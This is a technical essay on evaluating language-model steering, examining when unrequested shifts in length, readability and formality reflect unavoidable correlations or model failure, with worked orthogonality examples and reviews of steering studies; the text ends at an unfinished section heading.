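# Separating Unavoidable Attribute Correlations from Model Failure in Steering Evaluations

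## Steering tests, side effects and where correlations come from

A steering evaluation measures whether a language model can change one property of a text on request without changing the others. Suppose a user asks a model to make a paragraph easier to read, and the model returns a version that is easier to read but also a third shorter. The user didn't ask for a change in length, so an evaluation that tracks length will count the shortening against the model.

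If a model is asked to make a paragraph easier to read and also shortens it, it may be wrong to count the shortening as a failure. The shortening is the model's fault only if someone could have written an equally easy paragraph of the original length, with the same content and in natural English. Even then, the user must have wanted only an easier text, and many people who ask for one would also be glad of a shorter one.

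Word counts alone cannot show whether a simplified text has lost important content, as two studies of surgical consent forms illustrate. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Surgical Consent Forms in Non-English Language* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT-4o rewrote the liver surgery forms of seven Korean hospitals for a seventh-grade reader, with an instruction to retain all essential information. The average length fell from 1,487 words to 1,113. Specialists who did not know which version they were reading rated the new forms lower on their description of risks, though the difference was statistically significant only in an analysis that adjusted for hospital and rater. In the form whose risk score dropped most, the model had generally kept the list of complications but cut details of how severe they can be and how doctors manage them. In *Bridging the literacy gap for surgical consents*,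 forms from 15 large medical centres also got shorter when a language model simplified them, but three physicians (all authors of the study) judged the content comparable in every case, and a malpractice defence lawyer found each pair equally sufficient in law.

### The terms

Steering means getting a model to change chosen attributes of its output. An attribute is any measurable property of a text, such as length, reading difficulty or formality. Steering methods include prompting, further training and directly changing the model's activations, which are the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods across these types.

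*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) tests how models rewrite texts along four attributes. It gives each attribute an axis from 0 to 1, forming a "goal space" in which the source text, the request and the output are all points. Suppose the source text is at 0.7 for difficulty and 0.5 for length, and the user wants a difficulty of 0.3 with no change in length. The request is then at (0.3, 0.5). If the output lands at (0.3, 0.2), difficulty has fallen by 0.4, as the user wanted, and the unrequested 0.3 drop in length is the side effect.

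To compare outputs that moved by different amounts, Chang and colleagues divide the sideways movement by the total movement and call the ratio orthogonality. Here the total is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5, so orthogonality is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Lower is better, and zero means no side effect.

A request is feasible if some acceptable rewrite of the given source has the requested combination of values. A rewrite is acceptable if it preserves enough content and fluency for the task, and how much is enough varies by task.

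A reference rewrite is an acceptable text made from the same source, with the same change in the requested attribute, and used as a standard for judging the model's output. It might come from a human writer or from a search through many model outputs. Suppose a good editor lowers the paragraph's difficulty to 0.3 and its length ends up at 0.4. The editor's side effect is 0.1 and the model's is 0.3. The difference, 0.2, is the model's excess side effect, which can be attributed to model failure much more plausibly than the full 0.3.

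### Five sources of a link

Sometimes two attributes move together because of how they are measured. *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) lists a "reading time" for each form, calculated by dividing the word count by a fixed reading speed. No writer, human or machine, can lower that number without cutting words. The Flesch-Kincaid grade, the usual measure of reading difficulty, depends only on words per sentence and syllables per word, so a text can get shorter without its grade changing. Two of the forms in the trial have almost the same grade, 5.97 and 5.31, at 3,941 and 1,376 words. So if a steering evaluation uses Flesch-Kincaid and the easier paragraph is also shorter, the formula does not explain the difference in length.

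When a text has to keep its content, simplifying the language can make it longer. The professional editors who worked on one of those consent forms replaced "reimbursed" with "getting paid back", which turned one word into three, though replacing "appropriate" with "acceptable" added no words. The effect is strongest where readers lack a concept and the writer has to explain it. Wu, Sheffield and colleagues (2023), in *Elaborative Simplification as Implicit Questions Under Discussion*, collected about 1,300 cases in which a simplified text contains information that the original did not, and *Elaborative Simplification* (2020) cites earlier evidence that language learners benefit from such additions.

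All of this pushes length up, so it is hard to excuse the shortened paragraph by saying that easier texts are shorter. If the editor's reference rewrite had come out at length 0.6 because it explained two terms, the model at 0.2 would be 0.4 away from the reference, further than it is from the source. Heavy compression may even make a text harder to read. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) compared human texts with model rewrites and found that the rewrites that cut most tended to show larger increases in predicted reading time per word. This is a correlation across pairs of texts, and the reading times were predicted, not measured, but it does not support the view that simply cutting a text makes it easier to read.

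A third source of correlation is the meaning of the instruction. Many people would take "easier to read" to include "don't go on so long". The plain-language guidelines that an expert followed in *Simplifying informed consent as a universal precaution* list "be concise" alongside short sentences and simple words. If the instruction is understood this way, the shorter paragraph is part of what the user asked for, not a side effect. Researchers can also ask for brevity explicitly. *Making Knowledge Accessible* (Githinji, Melliou and colleagues, 2025) reports that two models cut biomedical abstracts to 83% and 85% of their length, whereas human simplifiers lengthened them to 109%. But the prompt told the models to be "concise and succinct" and allowed them to omit sentences meant for scientists, so they may have shortened the abstracts simply because they followed the prompt.

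Other correlations come from habit. People who write difficult prose tend to write formally as well, and a model that learns from human text learns the pairing. The pairing isn't necessary, since a court can summon a witness in short words and still be formal. A habitual correlation is one that is common in human writing but that a writer can break by trying. A request that goes against such a correlation, such as "more formal but easier to read", is an anti-correlated request. Length may also be tied to difficulty by habit, if much of the easy prose in a model's training data consists of leaflets, captions and children's stories.

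The last source of correlations is post-training, in which developers take a model that has learned from human text and train it further on selected instructions and people's ratings of its answers. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, gave models from before and after this stage the same human-written openings to continue, and kept only continuations within 20% of the human original's length. Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, flagged 98.5% of the continuations by post-trained models and 9.2% of those by models from before post-training. Since the two groups share an opening, a model family and a rough length, the gap must come mostly from post-training, but it doesn't identify which attribute changed.

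*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) reports that newer, instruction-tuned models use a narrower range of words and sentence constructions than human news writers or earlier base models. Because the models differ in generation as well as in training, instruction tuning may not account for all of the difference between them.

In the experiment by Anand and colleagues, the style shifted even though nobody had asked for a style. The same shift would presumably appear in a rewrite, whatever attribute the user named. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) gives a sense of how large such shifts can be. Even when asked for minimal edits, models raised the share of adjectives by 40–87% and cut pronouns by 31–56%, while people revising essays typically changed any part of speech by under 5%.

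### What a raw score adds together

Correlations that come from the formula or the language are forced, because no writer can break them while keeping the required content and fluency. They are forced only for a given choice of formula and task, however. A different formula can remove the first kind, and a task that tolerates some loss of content will weaken the second. Correlations that come from habit or post-training are avoidable, because human writers avoid the habits when they have a reason to, and a differently trained model would not show the effects of post-training. Correlations that come from the meaning of the instruction fit neither category. A writer could hold the length constant, but that would be a worse answer for a user who meant "easier and briefer".

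A raw side-effect score combines all of these sources. The evaluator sees only that length fell by 0.3 and can't tell how much each source contributed. The sources can also offset each other. A model might add 80 words of explanation that the language requires and drop 80 words of content out of habit. The measured side effect on length would then be zero, even though the user lost content.

The score also depends on the starting point. Chang and colleagues measure movement from the source text, so their score includes any effect that post-training has on every rewrite. Yang and colleagues compare the steered model with the same model unsteered, on the same prompts, which removes habits that are always present and leaves the changes that steering added. Both choices are valid, but a model can score quite differently under each, so a reader comparing published scores should know which starting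 point each paper used.

Evaluations can go wrong in opposite ways. One is to penalize every side effect, even those that no system could avoid. Yang and colleagues count the whole loss in fluency, relevance and other measures as a side effect of steering. Yet an answer steered to mention a concept unrelated to the question will probably lose some relevance no matter who writes it. When part of a change is unavoidable, no system can reach a score of zero. In the worked example, if the editor's drop of 0.1 in length was the smallest anyone could manage, a model that matched the editor exactly would still have an orthogonality of about 0.24. Worse, training against such a score rewards a model for doing nothing, since returning the source unchanged has no side effects.

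The opposite mistake is to excuse any shift that seems natural. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, count a shift as a side effect only if it is statistically significant and runs against what the similarity of the two style words would predict. If a prompt for "friendly" replies makes them less "professional", that counts, because the words are relatively close in meaning. A rise in a style similar in meaning to "friendly" never counts, however large it is. This rule is reasonable for picking out surprising cases, which is how Cho and colleagues use it, but it would be a poor general rule for fairness because word similarity is a weak guide to which styles must change together. In their data, it explained on average about 13% of the variation in how one style prompt moved the other styles.

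Excusing too many correlations hurts people with unusual needs. A housing charity may want a formal notice in very easy English, and a teacher may need an easier version of a passage that still fills the page. Both requests combine attributes that are anti-correlated in human text. If the benchmark does not penalize a model for following any correlation common in human text, the model can fail both requests every time and still get a perfect score.

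### Serving the user and doing what was possible

People evaluating steering tend to merge the question of whether an output served the user with the question of whether anyone could have produced a better one. The consent form trial by Emanuel and colleagues lets us answer both, although people rather than models rewrote the forms. The researchers randomly assigned 334 survey panel members to read one of three forms describing the same drug study, then tested them on it.

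| Form | Words | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long (original) | 7,080 | 10.69 | 65.7% |
| Medium | 3,941 | 5.97 | 79.3% |
| Short | 1,376 | 5.31 | 69.3% |

The short form would have badly served someone who asked for an easier form. By the formula it is the easiest of the three, but its readers did not do significantly better than readers of the original. The medium form worked better at nearly the same reading grade as the short one. Length may not fully explain that difference, since the short form followed a government template and the two also differ in content and layout. But the medium form is 44% shorter than the original, so an evaluation that penalized every lost word would have marked it down even though it served readers best.

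Trials like this are rare for model output. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, none of the studies it covers on model-written surgical documents showed better patient comprehension. Most evidence about steering is therefore about the attributes of texts, and only indirectly about whether those texts helped anyone.

A model can fail a user even when it has done everything possible. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) points out that a benchmark that draws its instructions independently will sometimes require and forbid the same keyword. The user will be dissatisfied with any reply to that request, even though no model could have done better. That dissatisfaction is what matters to someone choosing a tool, but a developer deciding what to repair, or anyone ranking models by skill, needs to know whether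 a better reply was possible.

Contradictions between keywords are easy to catch. Conflicts between attributes such as formality and difficulty are harder to detect, because the request alone does not show whether a given paragraph allows the combination. Chang and colleagues assume that it does. They keep each target within its attribute's range, since a very informal message cannot be made more informal, but they check each attribute separately, and two values that are each attainable may not be attainable together. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of requests with several constraints, tests feasibility by giving a strong model up to eight attempts at each task and keeping the task only if at least one attempt meets every constraint. One success shows that the request is feasible, but eight failures are much weaker evidence that it is not, since the constraints may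 conflict or the model may not be good enough, and the filter discards the task in either case.

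## Experiments that measure side effects in steered models

Chang and colleagues sent models 2,048 rewriting requests to find out how often the models change attributes that nobody asked them to change. They measured four attributes of each source text and output: reading difficulty, formality, lexical diversity (how varied the vocabulary is) and length. They published the results in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference, and concluded that even strong models have serious side effects. The strength of the evidence for that conclusion depends on what their metric counts.

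### The rewriting test

Chang and colleagues scaled each attribute so that the middle 95% of its values, measured across 8,303 passages from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and television recaps, runs from 0 to 1. That range covers US school grades 2.8 to 12.9 for difficulty and 78 to 1,509 words for length. A tenth of the axis is about one grade or 143 words, so the score penalizes unwanted changes of those sizes equally. This equivalence depends on how much the passages vary, and readers might weigh the two changes quite differently.

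From these passages they drew 64 source texts, weighting the sampling so that rare combinations of attributes appeared about as often as common ones, and gave each text 32 goals. Each goal changes three of the four attributes, picked at random, by between 0.1 and 0.7 in either direction and keeps the fourth the same. The prompt states the goal in words, for example by asking for a text that is longer, more formal and less diverse in vocabulary. It adds "slightly" for changes under 0.2 and "much" for changes over 0.5. The scoring sorts requested and achieved values into the same bands, so a model is not penalized for a change of 0.15 when "slightly" stood for 0.1.

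In the runs that compared models, the prompt also included an instruction to change nothing else, even if the result sounded unnatural or awkward. Given that instruction, nobody can defend an unrequested change as part of what the user meant. The instruction also doesn't require fluent text, which removes one reason a change might be unavoidable. The content check was loose too. A language model, with a researcher reviewing its rejections, excluded only rewrites that were not recognizable as versions of the source, at most six in any run, so a rewrite could lose many details and still count. More combinations are feasible under these rules than in a consent form, where the edit has to keep every risk.

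The scores come from three formulas. Write z₀ for the source's point in goal space, z* for the request and ẑ for the output. Steering error is the straight-line distance between request and output, ‖z* − ẑ‖. Chang and colleagues split that gap into a part along the requested direction and a part perpendicular to it, and divide each part by a different length:

- miscalibration = length of the part along the request / ‖z* − z₀‖
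- orthogonality = length of the perpendicular part / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

Miscalibration is how far the model overshot or undershot, divided by the size of the change the user requested, so a model that does nothing scores 1. Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the requested change and the actual change, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

### What orthogonality counts

When a user requests a single change, as in the earlier example of the easier paragraph, all sideways movement is a side effect. This is not true when the user requests two or more changes. Suppose a user asks for +0.4 on difficulty and +0.4 on formality, and the model raises only difficulty, by 0.4. The requested direction runs diagonally between the two axes, but the model moved along one of them, so the angle between the requested and actual directions is 45°. Orthogonality is therefore sin 45° = 0.707, even though no unrequested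 attribute changed.

| Requested (difficulty, formality) | Delivered | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4, +0.4 | +0.4, 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.707 |
| +0.4, 0 | +0.4, +0.4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.707 |
| +0.4, +0.4 | +0.2, +0.2 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0 |
| +0.4, +0.4 | −0.4, −0.4 | 1.13 | 2.00 | 0 |

Orthogonality measures any departure from the proportions of the request, whether the model neglected a requested attribute, overdid one relative to the others, or moved one it should have left alone. A model that ignores a requested change in formality therefore gets the same orthogonality as a model that makes an unrequested change in formality. A model that moves in exactly the opposite direction from the request gets a perfect score of zero.

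To separate these parts, let u be the movement in attributes the user did not mention, i the imbalance among those the user did mention, and d the total movement. Then orthogonality² = (u² + i²) / d². Only u is a side effect, in the sense of a change the user did not ask for. In the example above, u is zero, so the whole score comes from i.

The imbalance term can be large in this test because each request is for changes to three of the four attributes, so orthogonality can be high even without side effects. If the user wants three equal changes and the model makes two of them in full and changes nothing else, orthogonality is 0.577, or 0.816 if it makes only one.

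*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) uses a measure that keeps only the part corresponding to u. For each attribute that wasn't steered, it records how much a classifier's confidence changed from the unsteered model, then averages the absolute changes. On the example above it would give zero. The paper applies the measure to diffusion language models, which build a text by filling in words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Under stronger sentiment steering, which used 50 internal features instead of 20, the classifier's confidence that one model's text was formal was 94.5%, compared with 57.7% without steering. That change is a side effect on any definition, but the measure is no better than orthogonality for determining whether another writer could have avoided it.

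### How the models scored

The median steering error of Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model in its family in the test, was 0.452. GPT-4.1 did slightly better, at 0.429. Picking a random level for every attribute would give 0.770. Larger models were better at judging the size of a change. Within the Llama 3.1 family, median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter model to 0.455 for the 70-billion one. Orthogonality barely improved with size, and Llama-3.3-70B had the best figure in its family, 0.718.

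Squaring 0.718 gives 0.52, so in the median output about half of the squared movement lay off the requested direction. Movement in a random direction in four dimensions has a median orthogonality of about 0.91, so the model is clearly responding to the instruction, but not precisely. The headline score does not separate how much of the 0.52 comes from changing the one attribute the model should have left alone and how much comes from changing the other three in the wrong proportions.

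Changing the prompt did not help much. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Chang and colleagues tried asking for a plan before the rewrite, adding concrete editing tips, and including or leaving out an instruction to change nothing else. Adding tips and dropping the instruction reduced median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but orthogonality stayed high under every prompt. The instruction's small effect does not rule out that the side effects come from how models interpret the request, because the instruction covers only one attribute in four. A model could obey it perfectly and still get a high orthogonality score by neglecting one of the three requested changes.

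A smaller test in the same study used only two attributes, difficulty and formality, and requested one change at a time. In this setting, sideways movement and side effect are the same thing. The 8-billion-parameter model had a mean orthogonality of 0.147, which looks far better than 0.718, but it achieved this mostly by not doing the task. Its mean miscalibration was 0.986, about what a model would get for returning the source text unchanged, and in 135 of 1,024 cases it returned the source word for word. The low orthogonality score is therefore not evidence that a model can make the requested change without side effects.

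The clearest sign of a real link between difficulty and formality is that steering error was higher when prompts asked models to move the two attributes in opposite directions. Llama-3.3-70B's median error was 0.535 for these requests, compared with 0.404 when the prompt asked it to move both in the same direction. GPT-4.1, Qwen3 and a DeepSeek model showed the same pattern. A plot of the requests to change difficulty but not formality also shows that outputs tended to drift from informal and easy towards formal and hard.

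The gap of 0.131 probably overstates the error that the link adds, because the link also reduces error on correlated requests. Suppose a model raises formality by 0.2 whenever it makes a text harder. This brings the output closer to the target if the user wants a harder and more formal text, but pushes it away if the user wants a harder and less formal one. The error on correlated requests therefore makes the model's control of formality look better than it is. An equally skilled model without the link would probably have an error between 0.404 and 0.535 on both kinds of request.

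The gap also does not show that the model is at fault, because some of the anti-correlated requests may not have been feasible, and Chang and colleagues did not ask people to attempt them. But results improved when they took the best of many attempts or trained a model on the steering error itself, which suggests that at least some failures were avoidable. They also ran a small regression to check whether the correlations came from the source texts.

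All these models are fairly old. The newest OpenAI models in the test are o3-mini, from January 2025, and GPT-4.1, from April 2025. The 2026 experiments described below steered Llama, Gemma and Qwen models from 2024 and 2025. Among the models Chang and colleagues tested, newer ones were better at getting the size of a change right but hardly better at getting its direction right. That trend may not hold for models released in 2026. A fair comparison would run the same 2,048 requests on those models and score the unrequested attribute separately.

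### Two instructions at once

Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, measured whether a model can still control one attribute when it also has to control another, which is closer to the imbalance term. They paired humour with persuasiveness, clarity with politeness, and formality with assertiveness. The prompt specified a level from 0 to 4 for each concept. Three models of 11 to 14 billion parameters wrote arguments, stories and short texts based on structured data, with 75 test items for each task.

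For each item, a model writes one text at each of the five levels. GPT-4.1 then compares the texts in pairs, in both orders, and picks the one that shows more of the concept. Labroo and colleagues rank the texts from these comparisons and compute the ranking's Spearman correlation with the intended order. A correlation of 1 means the texts came out in exactly the intended order, and 0 means the levels in the prompt made no consistent difference. They do this with the concept alone, with a second concept held at a fixed level (averaged over all five levels), and with the second concept's level drawn at random for each text.

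| Model and task | Concept (paired with) | Alone | Second fixed | Second random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-12B, stories | Clarity (politeness) | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-14B, stories | Clarity (politeness) | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-11B, arguments | Formality (assertiveness) | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-14B, arguments | Formality (assertiveness) | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Llama-11B, arguments | Politeness (clarity) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

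The drops range from very large to zero. Adding an instruction about clarity did not reduce the Llama model's control over politeness in arguments. However, the model could not control clarity in arguments even when that was the only instruction (−0.02), so the clarity instruction may have had no effect that could interfere with politeness.

Labroo and colleagues conclude that models struggle to combine concepts that ought to be separable. They base this separability on earlier linguistic and psychological research that treats the concepts as distinct dimensions. They add that their conclusion only requires users to be able to tell the concepts apart and ask for them separately. That is enough to show that a user would be disappointed, but not that the model could have done better, because even when two qualities are easy to tell apart, expressing one in a short text can leave less room for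 the other. They didn't have human writers attempt the same dual requests, so they have no direct measure of how much control a person would lose.

Their table does allow an indirect check on whether a loss of control is unavoidable, though they don't use it this way. When formality and assertiveness were both requested in arguments, the Llama model's correlation for formality fell from 0.92 to 0.56. Qwen's fell only from 0.99 to 0.97 on the same kind of request, and its correlation for assertiveness stayed high, at 0.94. If one model can put the texts in the right order on both concepts, then doing so is possible, and most of the Llama model's loss must come from the model itself. The same comparison accounts for a large part of Gemma's collapse on clarity in stories. It can't explain Qwen's drop from 0.89 to 0.74, because there is no better-performing model to compare it with. The correlations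 also only measure order, so a model could rank all five texts correctly while using a small part of the range the user asked for.

The drop may also depend little on which concepts were paired, because a second instruction makes a prompt harder to follow whatever it says. In the Gemma stories, clarity control fell from 0.92 to 0.35 when politeness stayed at the same level across all five texts, and only a little further, to 0.29, when politeness varied. If changes in politeness were affecting clarity, most of the drop should appear when politeness varies. The result doesn't rule out a link, because a fixed instruction can still narrow the range left for the other concept. A useful control would pair clarity with a second instruction unrelated to style, such as the main character's name, and measure how much of the drop remains.

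### Steering through activations

Researchers can change the model's activations directly instead of putting the request in the prompt. They usually collect pairs of texts that differ in the target attribute, such as cheerful and gloomy versions of the same sentence, and record the activations for each. The difference between the two sides' average activations is a steering vector. Adding this vector to the activations while the model writes pushes the output towards the target, and adding a larger multiple pushes harder.

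Most evaluations of this technique, including the one by Yang and colleagues, look for general damage such as worse language or weaker safety. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) also measured whether steering one text attribute changed others. They steered 13 models with separate vectors for topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability while the models summarized chats, news stories and scientific papers.

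Braun and colleagues found that steering for readability at moderate strength mostly left topic, sentiment and toxicity unchanged. These properties shifted only when steering was so strong that the text broke down into repetition. This is some evidence against the idea that simplifying a text must change everything else about it. But it has little bearing on the shortened paragraph from the earlier example, because the study did not track length as a side effect and the prompt fixed the number of sentences anyway.

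Toxicity was the exception. Steering a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model towards toxic text made the sentiment of its summaries more negative, while steering it towards negative sentiment did not make the summaries noticeably more toxic. This asymmetry makes sense because insults are nearly always negative, but negative text, such as a gloomy summary of a plane crash, need not insult anyone. Prompting for toxic summaries had the same effect on sentiment, so the link is not specific to the steering vector. It comes largely from the nature of toxicity and from sentiment classifiers that count hostile words as negative. These classifiers might well fail to recognize a summary that was both toxic and cheerful.

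In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) examined a longer list of 67 behaviours, including conciseness, thoroughness and the disclosure of uncertainty, and found far more links. They steered two Gemma 3 models and one Qwen2.5 model towards each behaviour that responded to steering (47 to 52 per model), and a separate language model scored every output on all 67 behaviours from 1 to 4. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a statistically significant effect. The typical effect was modest, a change of 0.20 to 0.25 points, but vectors in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain these effects.

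A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in these effects. It runs from terse answers to answers that show more initiative, explain more and offer more structure. Length itself explained at most 19% of the effects. When Ong and colleagues scored unsteered answers on the same behaviours, the leading pattern accounted for only 9% to 10% of the variation. If the language forced these behaviours to move together, the same pattern should be prominent in unsteered text from the same model. It is much weaker there, which suggests that the steering creates a good part of the link. The comparison isn't exact, because unsteered answers differ mainly in the question they respond to, and those differences could hide a link.

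The links were also often asymmetric. Among pairs where each behaviour affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. Since the thoroughness vector raised both on average, it seems possible for an answer to be thorough and open about its uncertainty, and the loss of thoroughness under the other vector looks avoidable. One steering run is therefore evidence of what another could have achieved, much as Qwen's results are evidence of what Llama could have achieved in the experiment by Labroo and colleagues.

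These results all rest on a language model's scores. A second language model's scores correlated closely with the first's (0.93), but blind human raters reproduced the first model's ordering on only four of 15 main behaviours. Both models may tend to rate any answer with headings and caveats as thorough, in which case some of the measured links between attributes would come from the judge's scoring.

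In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could predict which concepts move together under steering. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model read short stories and rate, after each sentence, how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was. They used these ratings to build a map that placed emotions with similar rating patterns close together. Then they added a steering vector for one emotion and measured how the ratings of the others changed. Steering for sadness raised the anger ratings and lowered the happiness ratings. Closeness on the map correlated with the size of the side effect, at 0.65 for pairs of emotions and 0.42 for pairs of genres.

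For emotions and genres, the spillover mostly stayed inside clusters of related concepts. Bigelow and colleagues also tested a set of six arbitrary concepts, whose map had no such clear structure. The vectors for these concepts moved their targets less, and the other concepts in the set more, than the emotion and genre vectors did. A domain's structure therefore helps predict side effects mainly when its concepts are related.

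The map of emotions closely matched one built from human ratings of how pleasant and how intense each emotion is (a correlation of 0.93). The correlations show that the spillover follows similarity of meaning, which is useful for prediction. But the spillover was not unavoidable, even though sadness and anger are close for people too. The model was rating a fixed text, and a person can call a story very sad and not at all angry, so pushing the model towards sadness did not have to raise its anger score. Since the model only gave ratings, the experiment does not show whether its own writing would have become angrier.

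### Why the angle between two vectors is not enough

One could try to estimate side effects without generating any text by comparing the model's vectors for different concepts. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the vectors for "formal" and "hard to read" are only 40° apart, adding one also moves the activations some distance in the direction of the other. This seems to suggest that the model has failed to separate two distinct concepts.

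The angle between two directions is a poor guide even to what the model will do. Ong and colleagues found that cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of five variants 23%. Part of the reason is that the angle is the same in either order, so no measure based on it can predict that steering toward thoroughness increases the disclosure of uncertainty while steering toward disclosure reduces thoroughness.

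The angle between two vectors also depends on how the researcher made them. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) computed vectors for the same trait in two ways, by averaging differences and by training a simple classifier. The two vectors nearly coincided for compassion in two models and for honesty in a Llama model, with average cosines of 0.94 to 0.99. For honesty in a Qwen model, the average cosine was 0.80, or an angle of about 37°. If two estimates of one trait can be that far apart, an angle of 40° between two different traits is hard to interpret.

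The training examples also affect a steering vector's direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) compared seven ways of wording the training prompts for the same behaviours in a Llama 2 model. The resulting vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but steered about equally well. If the formal examples in a training set also have longer sentences than the informal ones, the "formal" vector will partly represent long sentences, and its angle to the "hard to read" vector will shrink. This overlap comes from the examples, and the model may still be able to separate formality from reading difficulty.

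In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) made a "medical" steering vector by contrasting answers to biomedical questions with answers to general instructions, and trained a small network to separate the individual differences behind it. In one layer of a Qwen model, the vector split into four usable directions: cell signalling and gene regulation, treatments and procedures, talk of research studies, and diseases with their complications. Adding the original vector adds all four, whether or not the user wanted references to research. The separate directions had more consistent effects. When a judge named the main concept that steering had introduced into each of 128 answers, the average similarity between the named concepts was 0.21 for the combined vector and 0.33 for the separate ones.

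Hiramatsu and colleagues state that the independence they claim is in the directions' effects on the text, and that the directions need not be perpendicular. So when activation steering produces a side effect, a fair evaluation has to consider that the vector may have contained more than its label suggested, as well as that the model may have failed. Giving the same model the same request as a prompt is an easy way to start separating these explanations.

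Even a perfectly measured angle between two steering vectors can't show whether the correlation between their attributes is unavoidable. For example, a model's vectors for "toxic" and "negative" could be 40° apart, and so could its vectors for "formal" and "hard to read". Toxic text tends to be negative mostly because of what insults are, but formal text is often hard to read out of habit, which a good writer can break. The angles can still match because an angle only reflects that the model associates two concepts, and a model can learn an association from a necessity or from a habit. To tell which it is, someone has to try to write text with one attribute and not the other, such as formal text that is easy to read.

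## What the measuring formulas force

An evaluator can work out from the formulas whether the formality and readability scores can move separately, before anyone tries to write formal text that is easy to read. If one score determines the other, there is no point testing a model on the pair. If the formulas share no inputs, they can't be the reason a model changed both scores.

Chang and colleagues measure reading difficulty with the Flesch-Kincaid grade, an estimate of the US school grade a reader needs:

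grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

Their formality score comes from linguistics. Heylighen and Dewaele (1999), in *Formality of Language*, proposed it, with each part of speech as a percentage of all words:

formality = (nouns + adjectives + prepositions + articles − pronouns − verbs − adverbs − interjections + 100) / 2

The formality score is based on the idea that formal language states explicitly what informal language leaves to context. "John Smith" identifies a man more precisely than "he" does, so nouns raise the score and pronouns lower it. Verbs also lower it, because their tense depends on when the speaker is talking. Conjunctions don't make language more or less dependent on context, so Heylighen and Dewaele leave them out. In Dutch samples, speech scored 42, novels 52 and newspapers 68.

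A quick way to test whether a formula forces a score to vary with length is to paste a text after itself and see whether the score changes. This doubles the word count without changing the style.

| Measure | Inputs | Score of the doubled text |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of words | Doubles |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | Words per sentence, syllables per word | Same |
| Formality | Shares of eight parts of speech | Same |
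| Type-token ratio | Different words, total words | Halves |
| MTLD | How soon words repeat | Nearly the same, if the text is long |

The type-token ratio, a simple measure of lexical diversity, is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. Chang and colleagues use MTLD, the "measure of textual lexical diversity", which depends much less on text length.

### Readability and length

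Suppose a clinic's leaflet contains this 24-word sentence: "The clinic will repay the cost of your bus fare for each visit, which you can claim by handing in your ticket at reception." An editor could split it into two 13-word sentences: "The clinic will repay the cost of your bus fare for each visit. You can claim the money back by handing in your ticket at reception." Cutting the average sentence length by 11 words lowers the Flesch-Kincaid grade by 0.39 × 11, or about 4.3, if syllables per word stay the same. Here they rise from 1.29 to 1.31, so the grade falls by 4.1, from 9.0 to 4.9. The split also makes the text two words, or 8%, longer.

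On Chang and colleagues' axes, this edit changes difficulty with very little effect on length. If a 480-word leaflet consisted of 20 such sentences, splitting them all would lower difficulty by 0.41 and raise length by 0.03, for an orthogonality of about 0.07. Even the 8% increase in length is avoidable. In "The nurse checked the pump and the doctor signed the form", replacing "and" with a full stop lowers the grade by about 2.2 and makes the text one word shorter.

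Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975) noted this weakness when they introduced the formula in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*. They fitted it to the test results of 531 US Navy personnel who read passages from training manuals. They remarked that a writer can easily lower a score by cutting sentences in two, whereas word length is much harder to manipulate.

The one hard limit is that the grade can't fall below 0.39 × words per sentence − 3.79, because every word has at least one syllable. A text at the bottom of Chang and colleagues' difficulty axis, grade 2.8, must therefore average fewer than 17 words per sentence. If a benchmark also required 20-word sentences, no text of any length could meet both requirements.

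Keeping the content can still make an easier text longer, as with "getting paid back" for "reimbursed". Three ways to describe the same risk in a consent form show how the grade responds:

| Sentence | Words | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The drug may cause thrombocytopenia. | 5 | 12.32 |
| The drug may leave you short of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. | 15 | 2.85 |
| The drug may harm your blood. | 6 | −1.45 |

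The explanation triples the length. The vague version adds only one word and gets the lowest grade, because the formula doesn't measure lost information. An evaluation that tracked only grade and length would score it best. If the task requires stating the specific risk in plain words, some extra length is unavoidable, and a fair evaluation should allow for it.

Technical terms also distort the grade once readers know them. Kincaid and colleagues thought that manuals that repeat such terms probably score as harder to read than they are for the technicians who use them. Each repeat of "thrombocytopenia" adds seven syllables to the count, even if the text defined the word on page one. A model that defines a term and then uses it freely may help the reader a good deal and still get a worse grade than one that avoids the term.

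### Readability and formality

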